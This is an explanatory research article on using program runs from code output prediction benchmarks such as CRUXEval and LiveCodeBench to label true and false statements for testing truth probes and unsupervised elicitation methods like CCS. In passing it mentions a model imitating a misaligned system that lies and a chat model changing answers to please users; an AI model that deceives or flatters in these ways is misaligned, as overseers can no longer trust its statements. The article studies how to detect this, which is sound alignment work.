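# Code output prediction as a source of freshly generated true and false statements

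## Why labels are needed that people cannot supply, and what running code offers

Code output prediction is the task of stating what a program returns or prints on a given input without running it. Researchers use it to test how well language models can follow code. A program, an input and a proposed output together make a statement, such as "this function returns 7 on this input", and anyone can learn whether it is true by running the program, however hard it would be to work out by reasoning alone. New statements of this kind take little effort to make. They are useful to researchers in another field, who try to tell from a language model's internals whether the model represents a statement as true. These researchers lack trustworthy labels for the statements that matter most to them, which are the ones people cannot judge.

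### Activations, probes and truth-like features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token is represented by a list of numbers called its activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the list has 8,192 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, favourable film reviews may lie at one end of a direction and unfavourable ones at the other.

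A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced such probes on image-recognition networks, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to language models to predict whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that truth probes fail in basic ways, for instance on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the probes had picked up features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

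In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements classified them almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they got the negated versions almost exactly backwards, marking true ones false and false ones true. Perhaps these probes had learned something like "these words belong together", which adding "not" does not change. Probes from the middle layers generalised well to negations.

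Any candidate for truth should therefore at least be consistent under negation, but this is a weak requirement. A truth-like feature is any property represented in a model that is consistent across statements and their negations in the way truth is. "True" qualifies, and so does "what people would say", since people who accept a statement generally reject its negation. "What Alice thinks" also qualifies if Alice's beliefs are consistent. These features agree on most everyday statements but differ on some others, so testing a probe only on everyday statements doesn't show which feature it tracks.

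### Searching by consistency alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned the weak demand into a search method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It is an early example of unsupervised elicitation, that is, of getting true or false judgements from a model with no ground-truth labels. They took a set of yes-no questions and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). They collected the activations for both versions and subtracted the average of each group, because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be which word the text ends with. Then they fitted a linear probe $p$ to make the following quantity small, averaged over all the questions:

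$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The formula uses no labels. Its first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and its second term stops the probe from meeting that condition by giving 0.5 to everything.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the CCS probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model held steady. This is some evidence that the probe was detecting something other than what the model was about to output, though the wrong answers did not lower the accuracy of most of the other models.

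The CCS formula gives a perfect score of zero both to a probe that gets every question right and to one that gets every question wrong, so CCS does not determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated it using whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so their reported figures depend on labels for that one choice. In an appendix, they described how conjunctions could in principle determine the correct reading without labels.

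A year later Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the ambiguity goes much further. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, as silly as you like, and let the probe output $h$ on the "Yes" version and $1-h$ on the "No" version. Both terms of the formula vanish. Truth passes this test, and so does "the question has an even number of letters". The theorem shows only that such probes exist. It does not show that training will find them, or that a linear probe can express them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random into prompts about film reviews, having introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. CCS and two other unsupervised methods, run on the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model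 Chinchilla, then recovered Alice's opinion and lost the sentiment of the review. (Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probe may have registered only whether the two sentiment words in the prompt matched.)

Newer methods have the same weakness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of them on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked for correctness, every method except ensembles of one type of probe produced judgements that matched political leaning more closely than correctness. The model was small (8 billion parameters) and could not write out any reasoning, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems. Their warning that a method's failure goes unnoticed when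 nobody has the right answers does apply to those systems.

### Burns's few remaining bits

Burns had foreseen the problem, and he argued in a companion post to the CCS paper that it might be smaller than it looks. He guessed that current models might contain nothing more truth-like than "what a human would say is true". He expected a future model that has much more knowledge than people to contain that feature and a second one for what is true according to the model, which he called its beliefs. There might be a third for what a misaligned AI system would say, but he did not expect hundreds. A feature for whether Bill Gates would accept a statement is of little use in predicting text unless the text has something to do with Bill Gates, so Burns saw no reason for a model to compute it all the time.

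If the list of truth-like features is short, one could try to write it down by running CCS to find one feature, running it again to find another that also scores well but is uncorrelated with the first, and continuing until no more turn up. The remaining step is to choose from the list, which takes an amount of information one can measure in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question, so it decides between two candidates, and three bits decide among eight. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits would remain at this stage, and he thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not make much difference.

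He hoped to supply those bits without labels. He reasoned that on questions too hard for people, the feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's beliefs should still give confident ones, and that this difference is enough to tell the two apart. An imitation of a misaligned system is harder to distinguish from the model's beliefs, because it would also give confident answers. For that case, he suggested that a liar has to keep track of its lies, so the points where the two features disagree should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones. He offered this as a rough sketch.

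Farquhar and colleagues disagreed with the premise, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and assorted famous people, and it has room for many features. One reader of Burns's post suggested that the number could be even higher, exponential in the size of the activation space. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and found that each probe worked well on the other kinds. The same probes scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, on cases where a chat model had changed its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains both general and specialised truth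 directions. These directions are not the rival points of view that Burns wanted to list, but a search like his would presumably find them too, so "a small number" looks optimistic.

If there were labels, one could still use them to choose, even from a longer list. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge from AI systems, wrote in a comment under the post that adding whatever labels one has can only make a method more likely to work. But if the method needs labels to perform well, he thought one should probably assume that it is overfitting, so he saw unsupervised methods as mainly useful for validation. He was unsure whether it is better to train on consistency and validate with labels or the reverse. Burns agreed about validation, but he could not see what consistency would add as a check on a probe already trained with labels.

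Choosing from a short list fits the first of Christiano's two arrangements fairly well. Consistency produces the candidates, and labels are used only at the end, when they can do little more than pick one. Having only a handful of candidates leaves little room for overfitting, but the labels must be right where the candidates disagree.

### Where human labels stop

Labels from people cannot pick out "true" from a list that also contains "what people would say". The two agree on any statement that people judge correctly, so a label cannot distinguish them. They disagree on statements that people judge wrongly, but there a person's label matches "what people would say", because that is what it records. More labels of this kind do not help, because each one supports either the wrong feature or neither.

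People's error rates vary by task but can be high. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators to say which of two blog posts a man had written, and the annotators were right 60% of the time. A pretrained model reached 80% after being tuned on labels it had generated itself, which had to be consistent and predictable from one another. Tuning on the correct labels gave the same accuracy, but those labels existed only because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Experts make mistakes too. Mathematicians write and vet the problems in FrontierMath, a research-level benchmark, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that still had to address errors in 42% of them.

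The task therefore requires statements that people cannot judge unaided, and labels that do not depend on anyone's judgement of those statements.

### A three-line program

Consider this function in the programming language Python:

```python
def f(n, x=7):
    for _ in range(n): x = (x * x + 1) % 1000
    return x
```

It starts from 7 and, `n` times over, squares the number, adds one and keeps the last three digits. For `n` = 3 anyone can follow it: 7 becomes 50, then 501, then 2. So "f(3) returns 2" is true and "f(3) returns 5" is false. For `n` = 1000 hardly anyone could do it mentally, but a computer that runs the function returns 205 in well under a second. "f(1000) returns 205" is therefore true and "f(1000) returns 305" is false. (The values happen to repeat every six steps from the fifth on, so a patient reader with a pencil can confirm the 205. Most programs offer no such shortcut.)

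Output prediction means giving the function's output, 205, without running it. The "true" and "false" labels on the two statements are execution labels, meaning they were obtained by running the program that the statements are about. People still choose the program and the input, and they have to trust the interpreter, the software that runs the program. But no one has to judge whether the answer is 205, and anyone who doubts the label can run the three lines again.

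The outputs in *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, come from running the functions in this way. Even very short code can invite a wrong answer. In one example, a function strips any letters "a" from the end of a string, and then any letters "e". Given `xxxxaaee`, it returns `xxxxaa`, because the string ends in "e", so the first step removes nothing. GPT-4 answered `xxxx`. A hurried person might well make the same mistake and label the statement that the output is `xxxx` as true, whereas the interpreter returns `xxxxaa` every time.

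These labels can single out a feature only if the model represents the answer somewhere. It is at least plausible that current models do so for a good share of programs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 93.0% of final outputs correctly on shorter runs and 77.0% on longer ones when it could write out intermediate steps first. With reasoning off, the figures were 46.2% and 32.9%. The figures without reasoning are more relevant to a probe that reads activations while the model processes a statement, before it has written anything.

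In Burns's argument, a few bits of information are still needed to choose among the truth-like features that a consistency search finds. Execution labels might supply them. Researchers could compare each feature with the labels on statements about programs that people could not follow, and keep the feature that matches. This is a proposal, not an established method. Whether it works depends on how many labels are needed to make the choice, and on whether a feature that correctly separates true from false statements about code also does so for other subjects.

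## Turning a program run into a labelled statement

To make an execution label, a researcher first fixes the text of the program, the input and the version of the interpreter. The string-stripping function with which Gu and colleagues introduce CRUXEval makes a convenient example. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```python
def f(s):
    s = s.rstrip("a")
    return s.rstrip("e")
```

Here `rstrip("a")` removes each "a" from the right-hand end of a string until it reaches a different character. The input is `"xxxxaaee"` and the interpreter is Python 3.12.

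The researcher runs the function in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network access and with limits on time and memory. The sandbox keeps a faulty program from damaging the computer. It also helps the label, because a program that cannot fetch a web page or read other files has fewer ways of returning something different tomorrow. On this input the function returns `"xxxxaa"`, since its first step finds nothing to remove. The researcher repeats the run several times and drops the program if the output ever changes. (A program that is still running at the time limit has returned nothing, so it gives no statement about an output. Whether it can give one about termination is a separate matter.)

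The researcher then records the output, writes it into a fixed sentence pattern, such as `f("xxxxaaee") returns "xxxxaa"`, and labels the sentence "true". To make the false counterpart, the researcher replaces the recorded output with a wrong one, such as GPT-4's answer, `"xxxx"`. The researcher should compare the two outputs before labelling the new sentence "false", because a supposedly wrong output is sometimes right.

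Each run gives one true statement and one false one, so the two classes are balanced within every program as well as overall. Without balance within programs, a truth probe could improve its score by learning to recognise programs about which most of the claims happen to be true. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found a similar weakness in a related task. They tested methods that use a model's activations or output probabilities to predict whether a program the model has written passes its tests. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they applied the methods to a new programming language, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81 over all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs written for the same problem. Much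 of the apparent skill came from recognising problems on which the model tends to fail.

### Four sources of false outputs

A plausible false output cannot be distinguished from the right one by its type, length or format. `"xxxx"` is slightly defective by that standard because it is two characters shorter than `"xxxxaa"`. In a single pair this does little harm, because someone who hasn't seen the program cannot know whether four characters or six is right. But if false outputs are shorter than true ones across the whole dataset, a probe can score well by tracking length. Another of GPT-4's mistakes in the CRUXEval paper fully meets the standard. A function receives the list `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1]` and appends four numbers to it, each copied from a position counted back from the end of the growing list. It returns `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]`. GPT-4 answered `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, which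 also has nine numbers and begins with the same six. The function would return this list if it counted back from the end of the original list each time.

Models' wrong answers are attractive as false outputs because they are often the mistakes a careless reader would make, but models err more on some types of output than others. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, studied a model that had learned to predict the values of all variables after every line of a program. Strings made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the outputs that this model got wrong, and `rstrip` was among the operations it mishandled. If false outputs came from those errors and true outputs from the whole benchmark, the rule "strings are false, everything else is true" would be right 63.5% of the time on balanced classes. Pairing each wrong answer with the right output of the same run removes most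 of this clue, but it doesn't increase the number of wrong answers available. Rahmani's model answered 85.0% of CRUXEval correctly, so only 15.0% of its answers could provide false outputs. Spacing and quotation marks can also give a model's answer away, so the researcher should parse it and print it again with the function that printed the true output.

Running the program on a different input can also supply false outputs. On `"xxxxeeaa"`, the function first removes the letters "a" and then the letters "e", and returns `"xxxx"`. This is the same as GPT-4's wrong answer, but because it comes from the interpreter, the program is certain to be able to return it. However, two inputs may share an output. When Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an input that makes the function return `"xxxxaa"`, it correctly gave `"xxxxaae"`. Using the output of that run as a false output for `"xxxxaaee"` would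 label a true statement false. A mismatch between input and output can also be a surface clue. The function returns `"bbba"` on `"bbbae"`, and a reader can tell that this is not the output for `"xxxxaaee"` without understanding the code.

Running a slightly altered program on the original input avoids that mismatch. If the researcher swaps the two letters, so that the function strips "e" first, it returns `"xxxx"` on `"xxxxaaee"`, which is the answer GPT-4 gave. Many alterations don't change the output, though. Deleting the first step still gives `"xxxxaa"`, because that step removes nothing from this input. Alterations that do change the output may introduce another clue to which statements are false, since broken programs are liable to return empty strings, zeros or the unchanged input. A dataset in which most empty strings are false answers has the same fault as one in which most short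 strings are.

The last source is a random edit to the right output, such as `"xxqxaa"`. It takes almost no compute, never runs out and preserves type and length, but it destroys regularities that real outputs have. Nothing in the program produces the letter "q", and a sorted list may no longer be in order after an edit. Editing numbers is safer. *Benchmarking Generative Models on Computational Thinking Tests in Elementary Visual Programming* (2024) describes multiple-choice questions whose wrong options come from arithmetic operations on the right answer. Even so, the edited numbers need to follow the same distribution as the true ones. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated 24,300 short programs whose answers are all single digits, so length gives no clue. Some digits are more common than others among those answers, and the paper reports this skew without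 correcting it. If someone added false answers to this dataset by drawing all ten digits equally often, statements with rare digits would mostly be false.

Benchmarks with answers in ordinary language have a similar problem, but some of their remedies do not work for exact outputs. *SWE-QA* (2026) has a model rephrase the correct answer to resemble the false ones, which is impossible with a string such as `"xxxxaa"`. *CodeReviewQA* (2025) takes its hardest wrong options from those most similar to the right one, and people then check by hand that they differ in meaning. A computer can do this check for program outputs. But when several false outputs are chosen for their similarity to one true output, the true one can be recognised as the one that all the others resemble.

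### Checking for surface clues

One way to remove clues from the output is to use inputs in pairs and exchange their outputs:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| f("xxxxaaee") returns "xxxxaa" | true |
| f("xxxxaaee") returns "xxxx" | false |
| f("xxxxeeaa") returns "xxxx" | true |
| f("xxxxeeaa") returns "xxxxaa" | false |

Each input and each output occurs once in a true statement and once in a false one, so a rule that uses only the input or only the output labels exactly two of the four statements correctly. Swapping the outputs works for any two inputs with different outputs, even if the function returns only True or False.

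With other designs, the researcher has to test for clues. The standard control is a classifier that is given only the claimed output. It is trained on outputs from one set of programs and tested on outputs from others. On balanced data it should do no better than chance. For 1,000 independent statements, sampling error alone can move its accuracy about three percentage points either side of 50%, so 52% is no cause for concern but 63% is. The classifier should be strong enough to detect properties like sortedness as well as length, since a weak one can pass a faulty dataset. A second classifier, given the input and the claimed output but not the program, catches mismatches like the "bbba" example. Unlike the output-only classifier, it may beat chance even when the data has no fault, because on easy programs the input and output alone often suggest what the function does. A probe has to exceed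 this second classifier's score before it can be credited with following the code.

Datasets of truthful and untruthful statements are generally prone to this leakage, which is the subject of *Judging by the Cover* (2026). The probe itself also needs a check, because a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can fit almost any labels on a small training set. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) therefore includes probes retrained on randomly shuffled labels. If a probe does as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, its accuracy is not evidence about the model. This check cannot replace the output-only classifier, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to surface clues as well as to the truth.

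### How a label goes wrong

An execution label can be wrong even when no person assigned it, most obviously because the program does not always return the same output. After their first selection left 320 contest programs, Chen, Bucur and colleagues removed two whose output varied.

Repetition finds such programs only if they vary often enough. When a program deviates with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing at least one deviation in $n$ independent runs is

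$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Software engineers know the problem from flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on unchanged code. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) uses the formula to calculate that 1,000 reruns have about a 63% chance of exposing a test that fails once in a thousand runs, and less than a 10% chance of exposing one that fails once in ten thousand. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) reports that it takes 170 reruns to be 95% confident that a test is not flaky, excluding tests whose results depend on the order in which tests run.

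These figures are less worrying for labels than for software, because a program that deviates once in a thousand runs has only a one in a thousand chance of deviating on the run that the researcher records. Variation is more dangerous when every repeat shares the same cause, because repetition cannot reveal it. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reports on 137 Python tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky. On different hardware, only 62 of them (45.3%) behaved inconsistently, and 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs. So a program can look stable on one machine even though it has varied on another.

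Python's sets are a common source of outputs that vary between runs. A set has no defined order, and when a program turns a set of strings into a list, the order depends on a number called the hash seed. By default, Python picks a new seed each time the interpreter starts, so calling a function a hundred times in one session gives the same output each time, but a new session may give a different one. Running each repeat in a new process with a new seed can expose this variation. Fixing the seed would make the output stable, but the label would then depend on a number that the statement omits and that nobody could work out from the code. Gu and colleagues avoid the problem by filtering out functions that depend on set order, along with random and floating-point ones.

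Repeated runs can also give different results when the program is fine. The list function above changes the list it receives, so a second call on the same list object starts from nine numbers and returns seventeen. Each run therefore needs a newly built input.

A statement's label can also depend on the language version. One CRUXEval function calls `str.removeprefix`, which Python added in version 3.9. On its listed input, the CRUXEval function returns `'hymi'` in version 3.9 and later but raises an error in version 3.8. The statement "the function returns 'hymi'" is therefore incomplete unless the prompt names the version, and the label is reproducible only if the version is recorded with it.

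Even when a program runs correctly, the label can depend on how outputs are compared. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004, so the claim that a function computing this sum returns 0.3 is false by exact comparison but true for most practical purposes. Gu and colleagues test whether `f(input) == output` holds, which compares values. By that test `True` equals `1`, `1` equals `1.0`, and two dictionaries with the same entries in a different order are equal. Comparing the printed text is also a valid test, but under it all of these pairs differ. When Chen, Bucur and colleagues graded models' answers, they compared structured data by value in some parts of their benchmark and required identical bytes in another. Had they compared text throughout, ignoring only leading and trailing spaces, they would have rejected 12 answers that they accepted and accepted five that they rejected. A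 cautious rule is to label a claimed output true only if it matches the actual output in both value and text, to label it false only if it differs in both, and to discard the rest.

### Other claims that a run can settle

A run establishes other facts besides the final output. In *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) used a tracer to record which line was running and the value of each local variable at every step. From the traces they made four kinds of question: whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has after that line, which line runs next, and what the program outputs. Answers to the first three kinds can be turned into true or false statements in the same way as outputs.

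Claims about variables need more careful wording. A line inside a loop may run a thousand times, so "x is 4 after line 3" can be true on one pass and false on the next. Chen, Bucur and colleagues therefore specify a checkpoint. In one of their programs, a loop runs 1,002 times. The variable `cnt1` is 500 after 501 passes and 2 when the loop ends. Exchanging the two values gives a pair of false statements whose numbers both occurred in the run. They also checked that the code they had added to report the variables did not change the program's normal output. A later audit still found seven cases with the wrong checkpoint, where the values were correct but came from a different moment in the run than the one in the question. They had to discard 69 predictions and collect them again.

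When choosing variables to make statements about, Chen, Li and colleagues skip assignments such as `a = 0`, whose result is obvious from the line itself, and objects with no standard text form. By default, Python prints many such objects with their memory address, which can change from run to run.

Errors can also supply labels. *ThrowBench* (Prenner and Robbes, 2025) is a test of predicting exceptions, the signals by which a program reports an error and usually stops. Prenner and Robbes ran faulty contest programs in a sandbox and kept those that raised an exception, which gave a dataset of 2,466 programs in four languages with 37 types of exception. In one example, a Python program calls `islower`, a method for strings, on a list. They balanced the types of exception, but for each language they added only 10% of programs that run without error. Of the 471 C# programs, 42 finish normally,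 so someone who always answered "true" to "this program raises an exception" would be right 91% of the time without reading the code. This imbalance matters less for their task, which was to name the exception. For true or false statements, it would be better to include each program twice, once with an input that triggers the error and once with an input that does not.

The same approach works for claims about which lines run. Most lines of a typical program run, but error-handling lines mostly do not, so a probe could do well just by recognising error handling. Pairing each line with one input that reaches it and another that misses it prevents this.

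### Counting and splitting by program

A single run can yield dozens of labelled statements, and a program with many inputs can yield thousands. These provide less information than the same number of independent labels, because one mistaken belief can lead to wrong answers on many of them. Anyone who believes that the stripping function removes the letters "e" before the letters "a" will be wrong about its output on `"xxxxaaee"`, the length of that output and its last letter. A true statement and its false counterpart together provide little more information than one label, since someone who knows that the function returns `"xxxxaa"` also knows that it does not return `"xxxx"`.

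Statisticians have a standard formula for the loss. If $n$ statements come in groups of $m$ per program, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a probe's errors on two statements about the same program, the statements carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 statements about ten programs and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 20. With one statement each about 1,000 programs, it is 1,000.

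In an extreme example from Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 30 of 400 cases use the same routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, with different inputs. The best of seven model settings answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and the other six answered none correctly. These 840 predictions mainly show that one routine is very hard. The team therefore resampled whole programs when estimating how much accuracy falls on longer runs, so that the 30 cases entered or left the sample together. The estimate was 15.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 12.1 to 20.1. Leaving out the routine removed 210 of 2,397 comparisons but narrowed the interval to between 14.0 and 20.8. Campos and colleagues resample whole problems for the same reason.

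Because of this dependence, all statements about a program, including those for different inputs and checkpoints, should also stay in the same set when the data is split to train and test a probe on labels. If they appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can link the program to an output from training, and its test score will partly measure memorization. Chen, Guo and colleagues keep all activations from one program together, including those from different layers of the model.

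What counts as one program is a matter of judgement. Campos and colleagues had solutions to the same problems in Python, C++ and Java, and they split the problems into training and test sets once for all three languages, so that no probe was trained on a problem in one language and tested on it in another. A copy of a program with renamed variables, or with a loop written out line by line, should likewise stay in the same set as the original. Programs from a generator are harder to divide, because hundreds of them can share a template and differ only in names and constants. Splitting them by program tests a probe on new constants, but testing it on new code requires keeping whole templates out of the training set.

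## CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench as label sources

A researcher who wants execution labels can start from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, two public benchmarks from 2024 that contain programs with inputs and recorded outputs. Both leave out programs that a person would struggle to follow, because they were designed to compare language models on problems that a programmer could also work through. The excluded programs include some of the most useful ones for choosing among truth-like features.

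### How CRUXEval came about

Code Llama 34B, an open language model from Meta, wrote the programs in CRUXEval. Gu and colleagues gave it the name of a function from Python's standard library, such as `str.zfill`, which pads a string with zeros, and asked it to write a new function that used the library function, along with five inputs to try. They did this for 69 library functions (47 for strings, 11 for dictionaries and 11 for lists) and got 102,000 new functions and 489,306 input-output pairs. The outputs came from running the code, so Code Llama's misunderstandings of Python could produce odd functions but not wrong labels.

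Each prompt contained two worked examples, and when these stayed the same, only about 5,000 of some 60,000 generated functions were unique. To get more variety, Gu and colleagues wrote ten examples by hand and used them in 25 different pairings. They also found that using random-looking inputs instead of common words in the examples made the benchmark much harder. When GPT-3.5 wrote the functions in an early trial, it used inputs like "abcde", while Code Llama used inputs like "mai2!". The outputs of GPT-3.5's functions were easier to guess, and Code Llama 34B predicted 50.7% of them but only 25.4% of the outputs of its own functions. Guessable outputs are also a weakness in a dataset of true and false statements, because a model can judge a statement correctly without following the code.

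Gu and colleagues then filtered the functions. To help keep the labels correct, they required that a function import nothing, raise no errors and finish within two seconds. Other conditions kept the functions easy. The code had to be between 75 and 300 characters long and could not use floating-point numbers, true division or exponentials. Any other operation on whole numbers needed at least one operand of 3 or less, and any operation on strings or lists needed at least one argument of length three or less. The filter would reject the function that repeatedly squares a number, adds one and keeps the last three digits, because both operands in its first step, 7 × 7, are greater than 3. This is true even for `n` = 3, when the function is easy to follow.

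The other filters keep the runs short, since Python can execute millions of steps within the two-second limit. Gu and colleagues counted steps that correspond roughly to bytecode operations, the small instructions into which Python translates a program. They left one function off their chart as an outlier because it took 3,175 steps.

They chose the size of the benchmark by measuring noise. From about 1,700 items they drew many random sets of different sizes and checked how often a weaker model came out ahead of a stronger one. With 800 items, Code Llama 34B reliably beat its sibling with 13 billion parameters, so they settled on 800 functions with one input each. At that size, the choice of items moves a model's score by about 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation), while randomness in the model's answers moves it by only about 0.2. The first figure is close to what the textbook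 formula gives for $N$ independent items and an accuracy of $p$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error for an accuracy of 63% on 800 items is 1.7 points, and halving it would take 3,200 items. Eight hundred items are therefore enough to rank models with little compute, and a researcher who needs finer distinctions can generate more items the same way.

### Scores from GPT-4 to the Code World Model

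In the autumn of 2023, GPT-4 predicted 63.4% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Code Llama 34B scored 41.1% and 46.0%. Even with written reasoning, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts on 54 of the 800 items. In one mistake, it answered True for a function that checks whether `uMeGndkGh` ends with `kG`, overlooking the final "h". Items like this one are convenient for truth data because the function can return only True or False, so the wrong answer is always a plausible false output.

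Gu and colleagues also tested whether the names in the code help models predict the output. They replaced the variable names in some of the functions with x0, x1 and so on, and the accuracy of three Code Llama models on output prediction fell by only 2.0 to 2.4 points. The functions are all called `f`, so a model has little information besides the code itself.

Meta's Code World Model, which Rahmani studied in February 2026, scored 85.0%. This can be fairly compared with GPT-4's 81.9%, since both models wrote intermediate steps. The Code World Model is a specialised system, and its score is only a lower bound on what the best models of 2026 could score.

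The model ran out of room before finishing the trace on 0.8% of the items and gave a wrong answer on 14.2%. Strings were heavily overrepresented among the wrong answers. This could have been because CRUXEval's string functions are more complicated, so Rahmani ran a controlled experiment. He chained simple functions, feeding the output of each into the next, and varied only the type of data. With numbers, lists, sets and four other types, the model got all ten test cases of each type right, even for chains of five functions. With strings, its accuracy was 75% for chains of two functions and 25% for chains of five.

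He had selected string functions that the model handled well one at a time, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors at each step were independent, the model would get a chain of five right about 79% of the time ($0.953^5$). It did much worse, so something about strings must make errors accumulate.

Rahmani blames the way language models split text into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token when it stands alone, but that token never appears in `a-.-.b`, where the same characters are grouped into different tokens. A model asked to split the string at `-.` may therefore fail to find it. This explanation fits the results well, although a direct test would need a comparable model that reads individual characters.

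A wrong answer about a string may therefore be weak evidence of whether the model can follow the program. If the model loses track of the characters, it may never arrive at the right output, and then none of its features can match the label. A researcher whose candidate feature does badly on CRUXEval should check the string problems separately before concluding that the feature does not track truth.

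How the code is written also affects accuracy. Rahmani took the programs on which the model had failed, split nested expressions into separate lines and replaced some string methods with loops over single characters. Accuracy on CRUXEval rose to 90.4%. He rewrote only the failures, so the score could hardly have fallen, and some of the gain may be luck on a second attempt. A rewrite that preserves what a program does also preserves its execution label, so researchers can use such rewrites to make a statement easier for a model to judge without changing whether it is true.

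### One contest problem, two tasks

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024 on the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records each problem's publication date. Researchers can use the dates to test a model only on problems published after its training data ends, which matters because several models did suspiciously well on older LeetCode problems.

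Two of LiveCodeBench's four tasks involve predicting outputs, and both use only LeetCode problems. In the code execution task, the model receives a program and an input and must predict what the program returns, as in CRUXEval. In test output prediction, it receives the problem description and an input but no program, and must give the correct answer. For example, one problem asks for all pairs of prime numbers that add up to a given number `n`. For `n` = 10, the pairs are (3, 7) and (5, 5).

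Although they differ considerably as sources of labels, the two tasks seem to call on similar abilities. Across the models Jain and colleagues tested, scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.89 between code execution and writing programs.

For the execution task, Jain and colleagues gathered about 2,000 correct solutions that people had submitted to LeetCode. They kept programs of 100 to 500 characters and applied the same restrictions on arithmetic, operand size and running time as CRUXEval. They also limited programs to roughly 1,000 bytecode operations and inspected the results by hand. They then randomly selected at most six samples per problem from those that remained, which gave 479 samples from 85 problems.

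Two of the programs that Jain and colleagues rejected show what such filters discard. One solves the prime-pairs problem by first building a table of all primes up to a million. Given the input 2, it returns an empty list, which a person can quickly confirm because no two primes add up to 2. The filter removed it because it took too long to run, even though the statement is easy to judge. The other program finds numbers whose squares can be cut into pieces that add up to the number itself, as 36² = 1296 can (1 + 29 + 6 = 36), and adds up those squares. For numbers up to 37 it returns 1478. Few people could confirm this in their heads, but a computer can do so at once. Jain and colleagues excluded it because it multiplies large numbers, which is reasonable in a benchmark meant to measure how well models follow code, but someone looking for statements that people cannot judge unaided would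 want to keep it.

### When the statement mentions no program

An execution label in the first task is correct even if the program solves the problem badly, because the statement is only about what that program returns. In the second task, the statement is "the correct answer for `n` = 10 is (3, 7) and (5, 5)". Labeling it by execution requires a program that solves the problem, and the label is only as reliable as that program.

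Suppose the prime-pairs program mistakenly stops searching just before half of `n`. For 10, it returns only (3, 7) and misses (5, 5). "This program returns (3, 7) on 10" is then true, but "the correct answer for 10 is (3, 7)" is false. The output is wrong only when `n` is 5 or twice a prime, so a researcher who checked the program on 12, 16 and 18 would find no errors and could use it for thousands of labels.

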